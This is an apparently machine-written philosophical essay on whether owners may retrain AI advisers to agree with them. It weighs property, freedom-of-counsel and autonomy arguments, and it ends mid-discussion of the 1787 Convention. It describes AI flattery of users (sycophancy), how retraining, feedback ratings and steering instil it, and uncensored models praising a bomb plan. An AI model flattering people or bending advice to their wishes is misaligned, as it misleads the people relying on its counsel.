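# The case for an owner's right to retrain an AI adviser toward agreeableness

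## What right is being claimed, and what would it let an owner do?

People now ask AI systems for judgments as well as chores: whether to take a job, sue a supplier or borrow money. An AI system used this way is an adviser. Whoever controls an adviser can often change what it tells people, for example by making it agree with them. Whether the person in control has a right to do this is a new question, but it draws on older disputes about property, the choice of one's advisers, and how far others may protect a person from her own bad judgment.

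Suppose the owner of a small joinery firm wants to borrow money to open a second workshop. She runs an AI adviser on the office computer, has given it the accounts, and asks about the plan every few days. Even when she rewords the question, it keeps telling her that the sales forecast is too high and that one slow winter would leave her short of money for the loan repayments. Eventually she pays a contractor to retrain the adviser until it approves of the plan, which takes a few weeks.

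She is both the adviser's principal and its owner. The principal is the person on whose behalf the adviser works and whose decisions it informs. The owner, here, is whoever has the power to alter the adviser, with or without legal title to it. Different parties often hold the two roles. When a bank sets up an adviser for its branch managers, the managers are the principals and the bank is the owner. Before the retraining, her adviser had candour, meaning that it reported what the evidence supported, including what she would rather not hear. The retraining replaced this with agreeableness, which researchers usually call sycophancy. The adviser now fits the substance of its advice to her wishes, and the forecast remains as optimistic as it was before.

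Training an adviser to be warmer is different, because it need not make the adviser less candid. If the contractor had taught the adviser only to praise her ambition before setting out the same shortfall, the adviser would be kinder and just as candid. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose among personalities that, by the company's account, change style and tone but not capabilities or safety rules. In one example on its help page, a user worries that someone read their message an hour ago and has not replied. The Cynical, Efficient and Candid answers sound very different, but each tells the user that an hour's silence proves nothing.

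Tone and substance are harder to separate than the menu suggests. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page on finer controls such as warmth, illustrates them with tips for a job interview. The cooler sample includes researching the company and confirming the logistics, and the warmer one omits both. That is only an example written for a help page, but there is stronger evidence. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a paper on steering models toward and away from sycophancy, cites a finding by Shah and colleagues that the agreeableness of a model's persona correlates with its sycophancy. The strongest correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. This does not establish that choosing a warm persona makes the advice bend, but an owner who means to change only her adviser's manners may also change its advice.

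A sober tone does not guarantee candour. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study whose participants could not tell flattering answers from objective ones, because both seemed equally neutral. One user in the study had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. So the joiner cannot tell from her adviser's tone whether it is still candid. The disputed right concerns the substance of the advice, since hardly anyone objects to a polite adviser.

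### How an owner can make an adviser agree

The easiest way to make an AI adviser more agreeable is to instruct it to be. Developers can do this in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* recommends using one to set tone, level of detail and style. Writing a system prompt requires no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses. The instruction lasts as long as the text stays in place, and an owner who has forgotten writing it can usually open the file and look. ChatGPT users can also choose a personality from a menu, which has an option for candour but none for agreement. This setting is easier to forget because the user picks it once and OpenAI applies it to all her chats, including old ones. It also leaves the weights unchanged.

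Unlike a system prompt, retraining changes the model's weights, so the model keeps its new disposition without being reminded of it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, retrained three small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained versions of each in eleven characters, including a Sycophantic assistant that always agrees, heaps on praise and excuses the user's mistakes. In outline, the model learns to prefer answers in the new character over its previous ones, then trains further on its own writing in that character. To test whether the character would persist, the researchers told the models, in eight different wordings, to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then measured how well a classifier could still recognise the character in the replies. Models given their character by a system prompt often returned to ordinary helpful-assistant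 answers. Averaged across the three models, the retrained versions kept their character best.

Those results pool all eleven characters and come from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so we can only guess how firmly sycophancy would set in a large commercial model. If the joinery firm's owner had only written an instruction, her bookkeeper could ask the adviser to ignore it and give a straight view of the loan, and might well get the old warning back. Retraining makes it much less likely that either the bookkeeper or the owner could get that warning.

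An owner who retrains an adviser to agree with her about one workshop may also make it more agreeable on other subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes training models on questions paired with answers in a chosen persona, such as a sycophant. When the training updates the whole model, the rate at which the persona appears on the trained subject is often consistently related to the rate on other subjects.

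Someone who holds the weights can also change the model's behavior without changing the weights, by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. This is called activation steering, and its effect lasts only while the steering is applied. Maiya and colleagues found that it kept two of their three models in character fairly well but made some answers exaggerated and incoherent.

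All this requires the model's weights or the cooperation of whoever has them. With an open-weight model on her own machine, the joiner can keep the retrained version for as long as she keeps the file. A customer of a hosted model depends on the host. OpenAI closed its self-serve retraining (fine-tuning) service to organisations new to it in May 2026, and under its timeline, existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already retrained will run only until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. One customer who relies on a retrained GPT-4.1, and will lose it then, says in a forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, that a prompt was not enough to give it a consistent personality.

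The last way is to reward the adviser for pleasing its owner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. In lay terms, a happier user means a higher number and a higher reward (Huffington, 2026, *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*). Winecoff (2025) explains in *Artificial Sweeteners* that the method has reduced toxic language and dangerous advice, but also encourages models to affirm what users already believe. Developers use it widely, so an owner may receive an adviser that already tends to agree with her. If her own ratings are then used to train the weights further, she strengthens that tendency. She can create a flatterer without meaning to, by giving criticism low ratings because it annoys her.

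Some experimental assistants pick up these signals without asking for a rating. The one in *Deep Personalization* (2026) infers from a user's reactions when it should have offered help and when it should have kept quiet, then writes the lessons into its own prompt as rules. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that store a user's corrections in an explicit memory. Neither design aims at flattery, and an owner could in principle inspect a prompt or a memory, which she cannot do with weights. Yet a joiner who dismisses every warning about the loan could end up with an adviser that no longer raises it. Because she never decided on this change, it is the easiest kind to forget, and a right to choose an agreeable adviser fits it badly.

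### Liberties, claims and immunities

"I have a right to retrain it" can mean several things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919), in the chapter reprinted as *Hohfeld on Rights*, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for quite different legal relations and drew bad inferences as a result. Philosophers and lawyers still use the distinctions he worked out.

A person has a liberty (Hohfeld called it a privilege) to do something when she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim when someone else has a duty to her to do something or refrain from it. She has a power when she can change someone's legal position, including her own, as people do when they sell or promise. She has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* shows how these combine in the ownership of a computer. The owner has a liberty to use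 the machine, a claim that others leave it alone, powers to lend it, give it away or abandon it, and an immunity against anyone else doing so. Each of these has limits. She has no liberty to use the computer to hack into someone else's, and the state may be able to take it as evidence.

Hohfeld showed that a person can have a liberty to do something without a claim that others not interfere. His example came from a Professor Gray, who had written that he had a right to eat shrimp salad he had paid for, although he knew that it always gave him the colic. Hohfeld found both a liberty and a claim in this remark, then described a case with only the liberty. Suppose the salad's owners tell a guest he may eat it if he can, but don't promise to let go of the dish. He wrongs nobody by eating the salad, and they don't wrong him if they hold the dish so tightly that he can't. The liberty alone doesn't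 settle whether it should be protected against interference, which Hohfeld called "ultimately a question of justice and policy".

Applied to the joinery firm, this splits the claimed right into three versions that need different defences.

The first version of the claim is that the state may not forbid the retraining. If no law forbids it, the joiner already has the legal liberty to retrain her adviser. She is also claiming an immunity, which means that legislators lack the authority to take that liberty away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US Congress, which lacks the ability under the Constitution to make citizens kneel daily before a cross. A defender of the right has to explain why an owner's dealings with her adviser deserve such protection, or at least why a government would need a strong reason to interfere with them.

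A bolder version holds that the developer may not block the retraining, whether by technical locks or by licence terms. This requires a claim against a private company, which has its own liberties and property. The argument that she is free to retrain the adviser, and that the developer must therefore let her, repeats a mistake Hohfeld found in an opinion by the English judge Lord Lindley. Lindley began with a person's liberty to deal with others and moved without argument to a general duty on everyone not to prevent it. She may also have signed the liberty away. Hohfeld imagines a man who owns the salad and contracts with one other person never to eat it. He loses the liberty as regards that person but keeps it as regards everyone else. In the same way, the joiner would lose her liberty as regards the developer if the licence banned training for flattery, or as regards her bank if she had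 promised it to keep an independent check on the plan. Such a licence ban is easy to imagine. OpenAI tells the public in *The power of personalized AI* that people can customise AI to their needs, but its specification for its models, as Fortune quotes it, describes the assistant as existing "to help the user, not flatter them".

The most demanding version of the right requires the developer to help, by running the training, handing over the weights or keeping an old model in service. Philosophers call this a positive right, an entitlement to a good or service, whereas the version against blocking requires only that the developer leave the owner alone. On this view OpenAI wrongs its customers by closing the retraining service, although it forbids them nothing. Customers can sometimes get help by complaining. TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality*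 reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and switched off GPT-4o, many who had used the older model for emotional support found it more agreeable, in the everyday sense of pleasant, and that the backlash forced the company to restore it for paying users. That is evidence that customers have leverage, but a duty to help would need some other ground, such as a contract, or perhaps a market in which the customer has nowhere else to go.

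Each version can be a claim about morality or about law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* describes a view that law and morality share one core concept of a right, but that legal rights should be justified by moral ones. Even on that view, someone can have one kind of right without the other. The joiner may break no law by retraining the adviser and still wrong a business partner who relies on its reports. She might also have a moral complaint against a developer's lock that no court would hear.

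### Where a defence could come from

A sustained published defence of a right to a flattering AI is hard to find. Most writers on such systems oppose them. Huffington likens sycophantic AI to ultra-processed food, which tastes great but does not nourish. Winecoff warns that by removing friction, these systems may remove the disagreement that helps people learn. They may well be right about the harm, but neither asks whether an adult who understands it should still be allowed to have such an adviser. Winecoff's suggested alternative, a system that challenges its users, depends on their consent, and an owner could use that point to support her own claim.

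In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post about ChatGPT's personality presets, Fidji Simo, who runs applications at OpenAI, writes that if she could edit her husband's traits she might think about making him always agree with her, but it is "pretty clear why that wouldn't be a good idea". Her point is that the edit would be unwise, which does not settle whether anyone else may stop her. The comparison is also awkward because a husband would have his own objection to being edited. Two readers' comments under the post offer more of a defence. One reader hopes that OpenAI will lean toward "autonomy and adult agency" over paternalism, which is interference with someone's choices for that person's own good. The other wants pushback from humans and consistency from tools. Eric Hartford does argue from ownership in his essay on uncensored models, but he objects to refusals and does not address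 candour.

The case for the right therefore has to draw on arguments first made for other purposes. The argument from property is that the adviser belongs to the joiner, and owners may alter what belongs to them. The argument from freedom of counsel, the freedom to decide whose advice to seek and on what terms, is that people may ordinarily surround themselves with friends and aides who agree with them, and an artificial aide should be no different. The argument from autonomy is that others may not stop the joiner from judging or choosing badly in her own affairs, such as the second workshop, and that this right to be wrong extends to the adviser she uses to make up her mind.

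## Does owning an AI adviser include a right to change what it says?

The owner of the joinery firm could defend the retraining by saying that the adviser is hers. Set out in full, her argument runs:

1. The adviser is her property.
2. Owners may use and manage their property as they choose, so long as they don't harm others.
3. Retraining the adviser is one way of using and managing it.
4. So she may retrain it.

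The argument from ownership doesn't depend on the owner's reasons for changing the adviser. Nobody would expect her to show that painting the firm's van orange was good for business, and on this argument she doesn't have to show that an agreeable adviser is good for her either. So far "owner" has meant anyone with the power to alter the adviser, which includes a burglar who steals the office computer, but this argument requires the owner to have legal title.

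Lawyers often explain what ownership includes with a list from the essay "Ownership" (1961) by Tony Honoré, an Oxford legal scholar. Honoré found eleven "incidents" of full ownership in mature legal systems. The owner has the right to possess the thing, use it for her own enjoyment, manage it by deciding who may use it and how, and receive the income it earns. Her right to the capital lets her sell the thing, give it away, consume it, waste it or destroy it. A right to security protects her against expropriation. She can pass the thing on to her successors (transmissibility), and her ownership does not end on a fixed date (absence of term). When a lesser interest such as a lease ends, the rights that went with it return to her (residuarity). The other two incidents are burdens. Creditors may take the thing to satisfy her debts (liability to execution), so a bank could take her AI adviser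 if her business fails. She also must not use the thing to harm other people (the prohibition of harmful use).

Alteration is not on Honoré's list, so the joiner has to derive it from other rights. The rights to use and manage the adviser seem to cover it. She can also argue from the right to the capital that if she may wipe the adviser from her disk, surely she may rewrite part of it. The prohibition of harmful use does not prevent this as long as she misleads nobody but herself. Honoré's illustration is that a man may use his car freely but may not run his neighbour down. The prohibition does apply if she shows the retrained adviser's approval to her lender as an independent opinion. Because that limit is part of ownership itself, she can't object to it as outside interference with her property.

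Honoré did not think an owner must hold all eleven incidents, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* describes continuing disagreement about which entitlements are essential. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* restates Honoré's incidents in Hohfeld's terms, as separate legal relations, so a legislature can remove one and leave the rest. For example, someone who owns a listed building in England needs official consent to alter its character but still owns it. Ownership therefore creates a presumption that the joiner may retrain the adviser, and anyone who wants to stop her must give a reason. With listed buildings, the reason is that other people value them. It is harder to find a similar public interest in the advice one firm gets from its office computer.

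### The argument in computing

Computer owners have complained for decades that manufacturers keep control of products they have sold. Richard Stallman, the American programmer who founded the free software movement in the 1980s, turned this complaint into a principle. One of the freedoms he demands for every user is the freedom to study how a program works and "change it so it does your computing as you wish". His movement's definition of free software also anticipates the objection of the joiner's critics. Under that definition, whether a change is an improvement is subjective, and a program is not free if users may make only the changes that someone else considers improvements.

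Stallman's freedom to change a program would protect a change for the worse, including one that makes an adviser less accurate. But it goes further than ownership does. It belongs to anyone who uses a copy, and it requires the developer to supply the source code, the human-readable form of the program. That makes it closer to a positive right to the developer's help than to a right to be left alone.

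The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued for the interests of computer owners in 2003, when Microsoft and a consortium of manufacturers were planning a set of PC security features called "trusted computing". One feature, remote attestation, would have the hardware issue a certificate identifying the software running on the machine, which the owner could pass to a bank or a website. Schoen (2003) explained in *Trusted Computing* that the owner could refuse to send a certificate but could not send a false one. Some banks at the time required Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another set it to identify itself as Microsoft's, which attestation would have allowed the banks to detect.

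Schoen's remedy was the Owner Override, an early form of which had appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). It would let an owner physically present at her computer generate a certificate showing whatever software she chose. Because a virus could not do this, certificates would still reveal changes made without her knowledge. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a blog post, welcomed the proposal and judged that it would largely prevent the owner's loss of control while keeping most of the security benefits. Schoen admitted that players could still cheat in online games and that what he called "paternalist" security policies, which protect users from their own mistakes, would remain hard to enforce, but he thought the owner's control mattered more.

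The joiner can take comfort from that last judgment, but the override itself gives her less than she needs. It lets an owner control what her machine tells outsiders. An owner who deceives her bank about her browser still knows which one she is running, but a flattering adviser misinforms the owner herself. Schoen wanted the owner to decide "in her sole discretion" whether outsiders receive accurate information, and in EFF's announcement he also called for designs that "put the computer owner's interests first". In the browser case, respecting the owner's decision also serves her interests. When the joiner pays a contractor to stop her adviser mentioning a shortfall, it may not, and Schoen gives no guidance in his proposal on which should take priority.

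In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes altered open-weight models, put the property argument more bluntly. His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, and he sees no reason for an AI model on his own machine to be different: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford was objecting to models that refuse requests, whereas the joiner's adviser has answered her question about the loan every time she has asked. But he also says that when he asks a question he does not want the model "arguing with me", and that complaint fits her situation fairly well. Like Honoré, he attaches a burden to the owner's freedom, telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter.

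### Right-to-compute laws

American legislators have begun writing a version of this argument into law. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" statute on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). In the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), lawmakers found that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression also embody a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. Under the operative sentence, which also appears in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions on people's ability to own or use such resources privately for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the language of strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to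 legislation.

The Act's definition of computational resources includes software, algorithms and machine learning, so it would cover the joiner's adviser if her workshop were in Montana. If a state agency there ordered small firms to keep their AI advisers candid, it would have to show an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive measure could serve. The Act's examples include dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public, and protecting people from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content. None of them covers a person who deceives only herself, and although the list is open-ended, a rule meant only to protect the joiner from her own adviser would be hard to defend.

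The Act would still give her only limited protection. It binds only state and local government, not Congress or the developer. It preserves every remedy under copyright and other intellectual property law, so a developer could still enforce a licence against her. It protects use "for lawful purposes", and a court would have to decide how much protection remains once another statute makes the purpose unlawful. The Act is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can amend or repeal. When the joiner claimed that the state may not forbid the retraining, she was claiming an immunity against legislators, and a statute they can repeal doesn't make that immunity secure. New Hampshire came closer with a proposed constitutional amendment, CACR 6, but Barkley and Chinault, two supporters of these laws at the Abundance Institute, report that it did not pass the state's House.

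No other state appears to have followed Montana by early October 2026. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* urged New Hampshire to become the second, by statute this time. That bill reached a Senate vote on 14 May 2026, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law and lists its status as interim study. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in July 2025, and a House committee reported an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The full House had not passed it by August, according to the status page for the Ohio House's *House Bill 392*. South Carolina legislators also introduced a bill. An Idaho measure failed in committee and South Dakota was considering one, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills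 Skyrocket*.

The Ohio bill would suit the joiner better than Montana's law. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's summary, the bill as introduced protects the lawful "use, development, deployment, or possession" of a computational resource, while Montana's phrase is "own or make use of". Retraining is plausibly a use, but it is more obviously a kind of development.

Neither supporters nor critics of these laws seem to have had flattery in mind. Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family told that its local AI system is too powerful to run without special approval. They object to limits on how much computing power people may have, and would rely mainly on existing law against harmful conduct. The critics Gizmodo cites expect the laws to benefit mainly large corporations, whose AI projects would face less state and local regulation. Gizmodo also found the Montana law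 nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council. An owner at home might still benefit, because the protection does not depend on the size of the computer.

### Rented advisers

The argument does not apply to most people who consult an AI adviser, because they do not own one. They use an app or a website, and the model runs on the developer's machines. The customer has few of Honoré's incidents of ownership beyond a limited right of use. She does not possess the model, cannot sell it, and loses access if the developer withdraws it. She may ask for small adjustments, but her right of use does not itself entitle her to alter the model. Whether she can retrain it depends on her contract with the developer, which may also have its own reasons, including free-speech reasons, for refusing to supply a flatterer.

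Having the file on her own disk may not make her its owner either. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), which concerned second-hand copies of design software sold on eBay, a US appeals court held that the customers who first acquired the copies from Autodesk had never owned them. This was because Autodesk had called the transaction a licence, significantly restricted transfer of the software, and imposed notable restrictions on its use. Ownership also matters for alteration, because US copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a program, but not someone who merely has a licence, adapt it when that is an essential step in using it with a machine. Nobody has yet settled how far copyright protects a model's weights, so it is hard to say what a developer could enforce if its licence forbade retraining for flattery.

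The joiner can answer that a licence nobody can negotiate is a poor reason to deny her control. Schoen replied similarly to engineers who defended attestation as voluntary, arguing that the freedom to decline a certificate is worth little if the services people need all demand one. Stallman goes further on hosted software. In "Who Does That Server Really Serve?" (2010), he argued that people who do their own computing on someone else's server give up control of it, whatever licence covers the program. He advised them to stop using such services and run their own copy. That is sensible advice for someone who cares about control, but the joiner concedes the objection if she relies on it, because she gains the owner's freedom only by becoming an owner. Schoen's argument is strongest in a market without alternatives, and it supports regulating powerful sellers more than it supports a property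 right in what they rent out.

### When the owner is not the user

Property law gives control of an AI adviser to its owner, who is often not the person it advises. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, raised the general problem in "The Coming Civil War over General-Purpose Computing" (2012). Even if the campaign for owners' control succeeds, people will still spend much of their lives using computers that belong to somebody else, and Doctorow thought it much harder to say what owners owe to users than to defend owners against manufacturers. Schoen's proposal already had this problem. An employer that owns the office computers holds the credentials needed for the override, and the employees have to live with the policies it sets.

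If ownership includes a right to change what an adviser says, a bank that owns the adviser its branch managers use may retrain it to approve of whatever head office wants to sell. A manager who asks whether a product suits her customers will then get head office's answer. The managers would have no property right to make the adviser agree with them, even though they are the ones receiving its advice, because the bank owns it.

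An owner has two replies. The first is that employers already decide what goes into staff manuals, and a manual can be one-sided without anyone doubting the firm's right to print it. This works if the managers know whose views they are reading. It works less well if head office presents the adviser as impartial, and then the prohibition of harmful use may apply. The second reply is to confine the right to owners who are their own principals, as the joiner mostly is. This avoids the bank case, but it makes the property argument depend on the argument from autonomy, which it was supposed to do without. The joiner and the bank have equally good title to their advisers, and the restriction favours the joiner only because she is making a decision about her own affairs.

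### Toasters and barometers

The owner of Hartford's toaster and knife decides what he wants before using them, but the joiner consults her adviser partly to find out what she should want. She wants a second workshop, she wants the firm to survive, and she very much wants to hear that these are compatible. The principle "It should do what I want" does not determine which of these wishes the contractor should train for.

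Philipp Weidmann, who wrote a tool for altering open-weight models, offers a comparison closer to advice. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he tells NPR that AI is an information processing and retrieval system like a search engine, and that models are "tools". The same report gives a reason to doubt that this comparison covers everything. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, describes altered models that cheerfully call a plan to build a bomb a great idea. He worries about their effect on someone with no other social connection. His example is extreme and its victims would be other people, but search engines don't usually praise their users' plans, and the joiner is paying for an adviser that does.

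A sailor who dislikes bad news wrongs nobody if he glues the needle of his own barometer to "Fair". He could also throw the barometer overboard, which would be safer because he would then know that he lacks a forecast. This weakens the joiner's argument that she may alter her adviser because she may destroy it. Deleting the adviser would leave her without advice, whereas retraining it would leave her with advice that may be false and that she may come to believe. But this difference affects only her, and Honoré's prohibition concerns what happens to others, so property rights alone permit her to do either.

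The owner can also point to things that shape belief more directly than a barometer does. People own partisan newspapers and books of horoscopes. If she cuts the gloomy chapters out of her book on small business, the book is still hers, and she had every right to cut them. An adviser differs from a book in that it can produce new reasons for each new plan she thinks of. That may well make it more dangerous to her, but it is hard to see how it could weaken her ownership.

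### If the adviser had interests of its own

All of this assumes that an adviser is something a person can own. In "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that some possible AI systems would not be. They reason that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that an AI could exist that differed from human beings in no relevant way. They don't think that being made of silicon or having a manufacturer would count as relevant. They suggest that people might owe such an AI more than they owe a human stranger, because they would have created it and shaped its character, somewhat as parents do. If the joiner's adviser were such a being, it would not be her property and she could not alter it at will.

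Their later paper, "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020), comes closer to flattery. They argue that an AI with a moral standing like ours should have a proper sense of its own worth and be free to adopt values its designers did not choose. They give the example of a conscious space probe designed to be eager to die on a mission to the sun, and they think its eagerness does not excuse what the designers did. By the same reasoning, an owner who retrained an AI with that standing to defer to her could not justify doing so by pointing out that it was now happy to agree.

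The owner's best reply is that Schwitzgebel and Garza defend the rights of possible systems, and nobody has shown that the adviser on an office computer is one of them. A weaker reply is that the developer didn't ask the adviser before training it to be candid either, so any objection to retraining would also condemn the original training. But Schwitzgebel and Garza care about the character that training produces, and they could object to servility without objecting to candour. An adviser could also have a status between thing and person, as a dog does. A dog's owner may train it to be obedient, but the law forbids her to do so cruelly. If advisers turned out to have modest interests of that sort, the joiner might still own her adviser but face restrictions on how the contractor retrained it.

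### Open weights at home

The property argument is strongest for someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer, consults it about her own affairs and shares its advice with nobody. She has the model file, and her licence may well allow her to retrain it to be more agreeable. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models, permits users to modify the work and has no clause about candour. Other open-weight licences list forbidden uses, which she would have to check. She also doesn't have to settle for a much weaker adviser. Michigan Public cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the most capable closed ones.

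On these facts, the owner has a liberty to retrain the adviser, and the developer can't complain if its licence allows the change. She also has a claim that others leave the machine alone. If her brother was worried about her and restored the old weights without her permission, he would be interfering with her property, even if he meant well and her sales forecast was bad. A rule against such retraining would be difficult and intrusive to enforce, because developers cannot see what people ask a model they run on their own computers.

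The argument gives her no claim to anyone's help. The contractor may turn the job down, and no one owes her a new model if the retraining spoils this one. The sailor cannot copy his barometer, but she can copy the model's original weights and would be wise to do so. She could then still ask the candid version about the loan. Her liberty to retrain the model doesn't depend on keeping that copy, just as the sailor's liberty doesn't depend on owning a second barometer.

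## Where does the freedom to choose one's own counsellors come from?

The argument from property does little to support someone who only rents an AI adviser. The argument from freedom of counsel may support her better, because it doesn't depend on who owns the machine. Hardly anyone thinks the law should send a critic to people whose friends and aides all agree with them. If she may hire a cousin who likes all her plans, it seems she may also have an AI adviser that agrees with them.

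The best-known arguments for this freedom come from disputes about government, because kings and presidents have had to defend it. Private people rarely have to, since others seldom try to choose their friends for them. Some of the arguments about government apply to a joinery firm better than others.

### Counsel and command

"Do this" can be an order or a piece of advice. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Hobbes distinguished the two by the reasons given for them. Someone who commands offers no reason except his own will, and Hobbes concluded that he must be seeking some benefit for himself. Someone who gives counsel has to argue from the benefit to the person he is advising, though he may have other motives.

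Hobbes argued that nobody is bound to follow counsel. A man can be bound to obey a command if he has promised to, but if he ignores good advice, the harm is his own, and if he promises to follow advice, he turns it into a command. Hobbes also argued that "no man can pretend a right to be of another man's counsel", where "pretend" means claim. Counsel is supposed to benefit the person who receives it, so anyone who insists on giving it shows that he wants something for himself, such as knowledge of the other man's plans.

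In Hohfeld's terms, the joiner has a liberty to ignore her adviser, and nobody has a claim to advise her. Her worried brother can't insist on a say in the loan, and a developer can't insist that its candid model stay in the conversation. Hobbes, however, gives her no immunity against the state. He thought subjects were free only where the sovereign had made no law, and he would let the commonwealth punish anyone who counselled others to break the law.

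Other passages in chapter 25 of *Leviathan* are less helpful to her case. Hobbes wrote that anyone who asks for counsel permits the counsellor to advise "as he shall think best", and so can't fairly punish him for the advice. Hobbes was protecting councillors from angry sovereigns, and retraining punishes nobody if the adviser has no interests of its own. But he was also describing what it means to ask, and a person who has fixed the answer in advance isn't really asking. Hobbes similarly thought an assembly should take no more counsel once anyone could tell which way it leaned, because its deliberation was over. By that standard, the joiner should have stopped asking about the workshop and not paid the contractor.

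She could reply that the adviser was never neutral. Hobbes complained that counsellors often have their own ends and passions, and his first condition for a good counsellor was that the counsellor's interests not conflict with those of the person advised. Perhaps the developer trained the model to be pessimistic about loans because it feared complaints from ruined borrowers. Retraining would then bring the adviser back into line with her interests. That is a fair reason to remove a bias, but it doesn't justify adding one in the other direction, because her interests include the firm's survival as well as the second workshop.

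The retrained adviser probably does not give counsel in Hobbes's sense. It recommends the loan because the joiner wanted it to, and Hobbes held that a recommendation whose reason is someone's will is a command. A follower of Hobbes could say that she is completely free to choose her counsellors but no longer has one. She might not mind. Hobbes thought a man did best by hearing many prudent counsellors separately, but he ranked relying only on one's own judgment second, well ahead of following a divided council, which he compared to playing tennis while being carried about in a wheelbarrow. He did not consider the case of a man who relies only on his own judgment while believing that he has taken advice.

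### The quarrel of 1642

Hobbes was writing after a civil war fought partly over the king's choice of advisers. On 1 June 1642, less than three months before the war began, the English Parliament published its Nineteen Propositions to Charles I, in which it blamed the kingdom's dangers partly on the "evill Counsels" of disloyal men. Under the first proposition, privy councillors would lose their places unless both Houses approved of them. The second would stop the king from settling great affairs on the advice of private men or unsworn councillors. It would also limit the council to between fifteen and twenty-five members and invalidate public acts within the council's province unless a majority of members had signed them.

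*Propositions Made by Both Houses of Parliament* is a pamphlet that printed Parliament's demands with Charles I's refusal. Two of his advisers, Sir John Colepeper and Viscount Falkland, wrote the refusal, and its modern editor is unsure that Charles read its most famous passage. Some of the reasons concern fairness to his councillors. Parliament had charged them with no particular offence, and he would not dismiss faithful servants for following their consciences. He also saw that a power to approve his councillors was in effect a power to choose them. He would have preferred to let Parliament nominate councillors and keep the power of approval himself, though he meant to grant neither power.

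Charles's argument about new laws is more relevant to the joiner. A bill needed the king's assent, and Charles argued that he could not answer freely unless he could use "the Libertie of every one of you, and of every Subject" and take advice from anyone, sworn or unsworn. The decision legally rested on his judgment and conscience, so he could also decide how to inform them. He thought it most unreasonable that the Lords and Commons should be the only people who could advise him on their own proposal. He would treat his councillors as councillors, "not as Our Tutors and Guardians".

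This is a good argument, and it applies to people who aren't monarchs. Someone with the right to make a decision also has the right to choose how to inform herself about it, because anyone who could choose her advisers could largely choose the decision. Charles himself claimed this freedom as one that all his subjects already had. The joiner, for example, decides whether to take the loan. If the bank could make her consult only an adviser it chose, the decision would partly be the bank's.

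The argument supports retraining less directly. Charles wanted to consult people "well able to Inform and Advise Us", and an adviser trained to agree tells its owner little. She could answer, roughly as Charles did, that it is up to her to decide how best to inform her judgment, even if she decides badly. But in return for keeping the choice of counsellors, Charles agreed that they would answer for their own conduct. He promised to leave even his closest associates to the justice of the law if Parliament brought a particular charge and enough proof, and he accepted that the Commons could impeach men who broke the law on his own orders. The owner cannot offer the same, because no court can impeach a retrained adviser.

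Parliament also had a point. The king's decisions bound whole kingdoms, so his subjects had good reason to care who advised him. Far fewer people are affected by who advises the owner of a joinery firm.

### A president without a council

The question came up again at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where some delegates wanted to give the president a council of advisers with separate authority. The Convention refused. Justice Antonin Scalia recounted this history in his dissent in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) and took the refusal as evidence that the founders deliberately kept executive power undivided.

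George Mason of Virginia made the last serious attempt to give the president a council, a few days before the Convention ended. He wanted six members, two from each region of the country, whom the president would not pick. He warned the delegates that even the Ottoman sultan had a council, the divan. Without one, he wrote afterwards, a president would lack proper information and would generally take direction from "minions and favorites". Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania reported that a committee had decided against a council because a president might persuade it to agree to bad measures and then shelter behind it. Both men were worried about a president surrounded by people who agreed with him.

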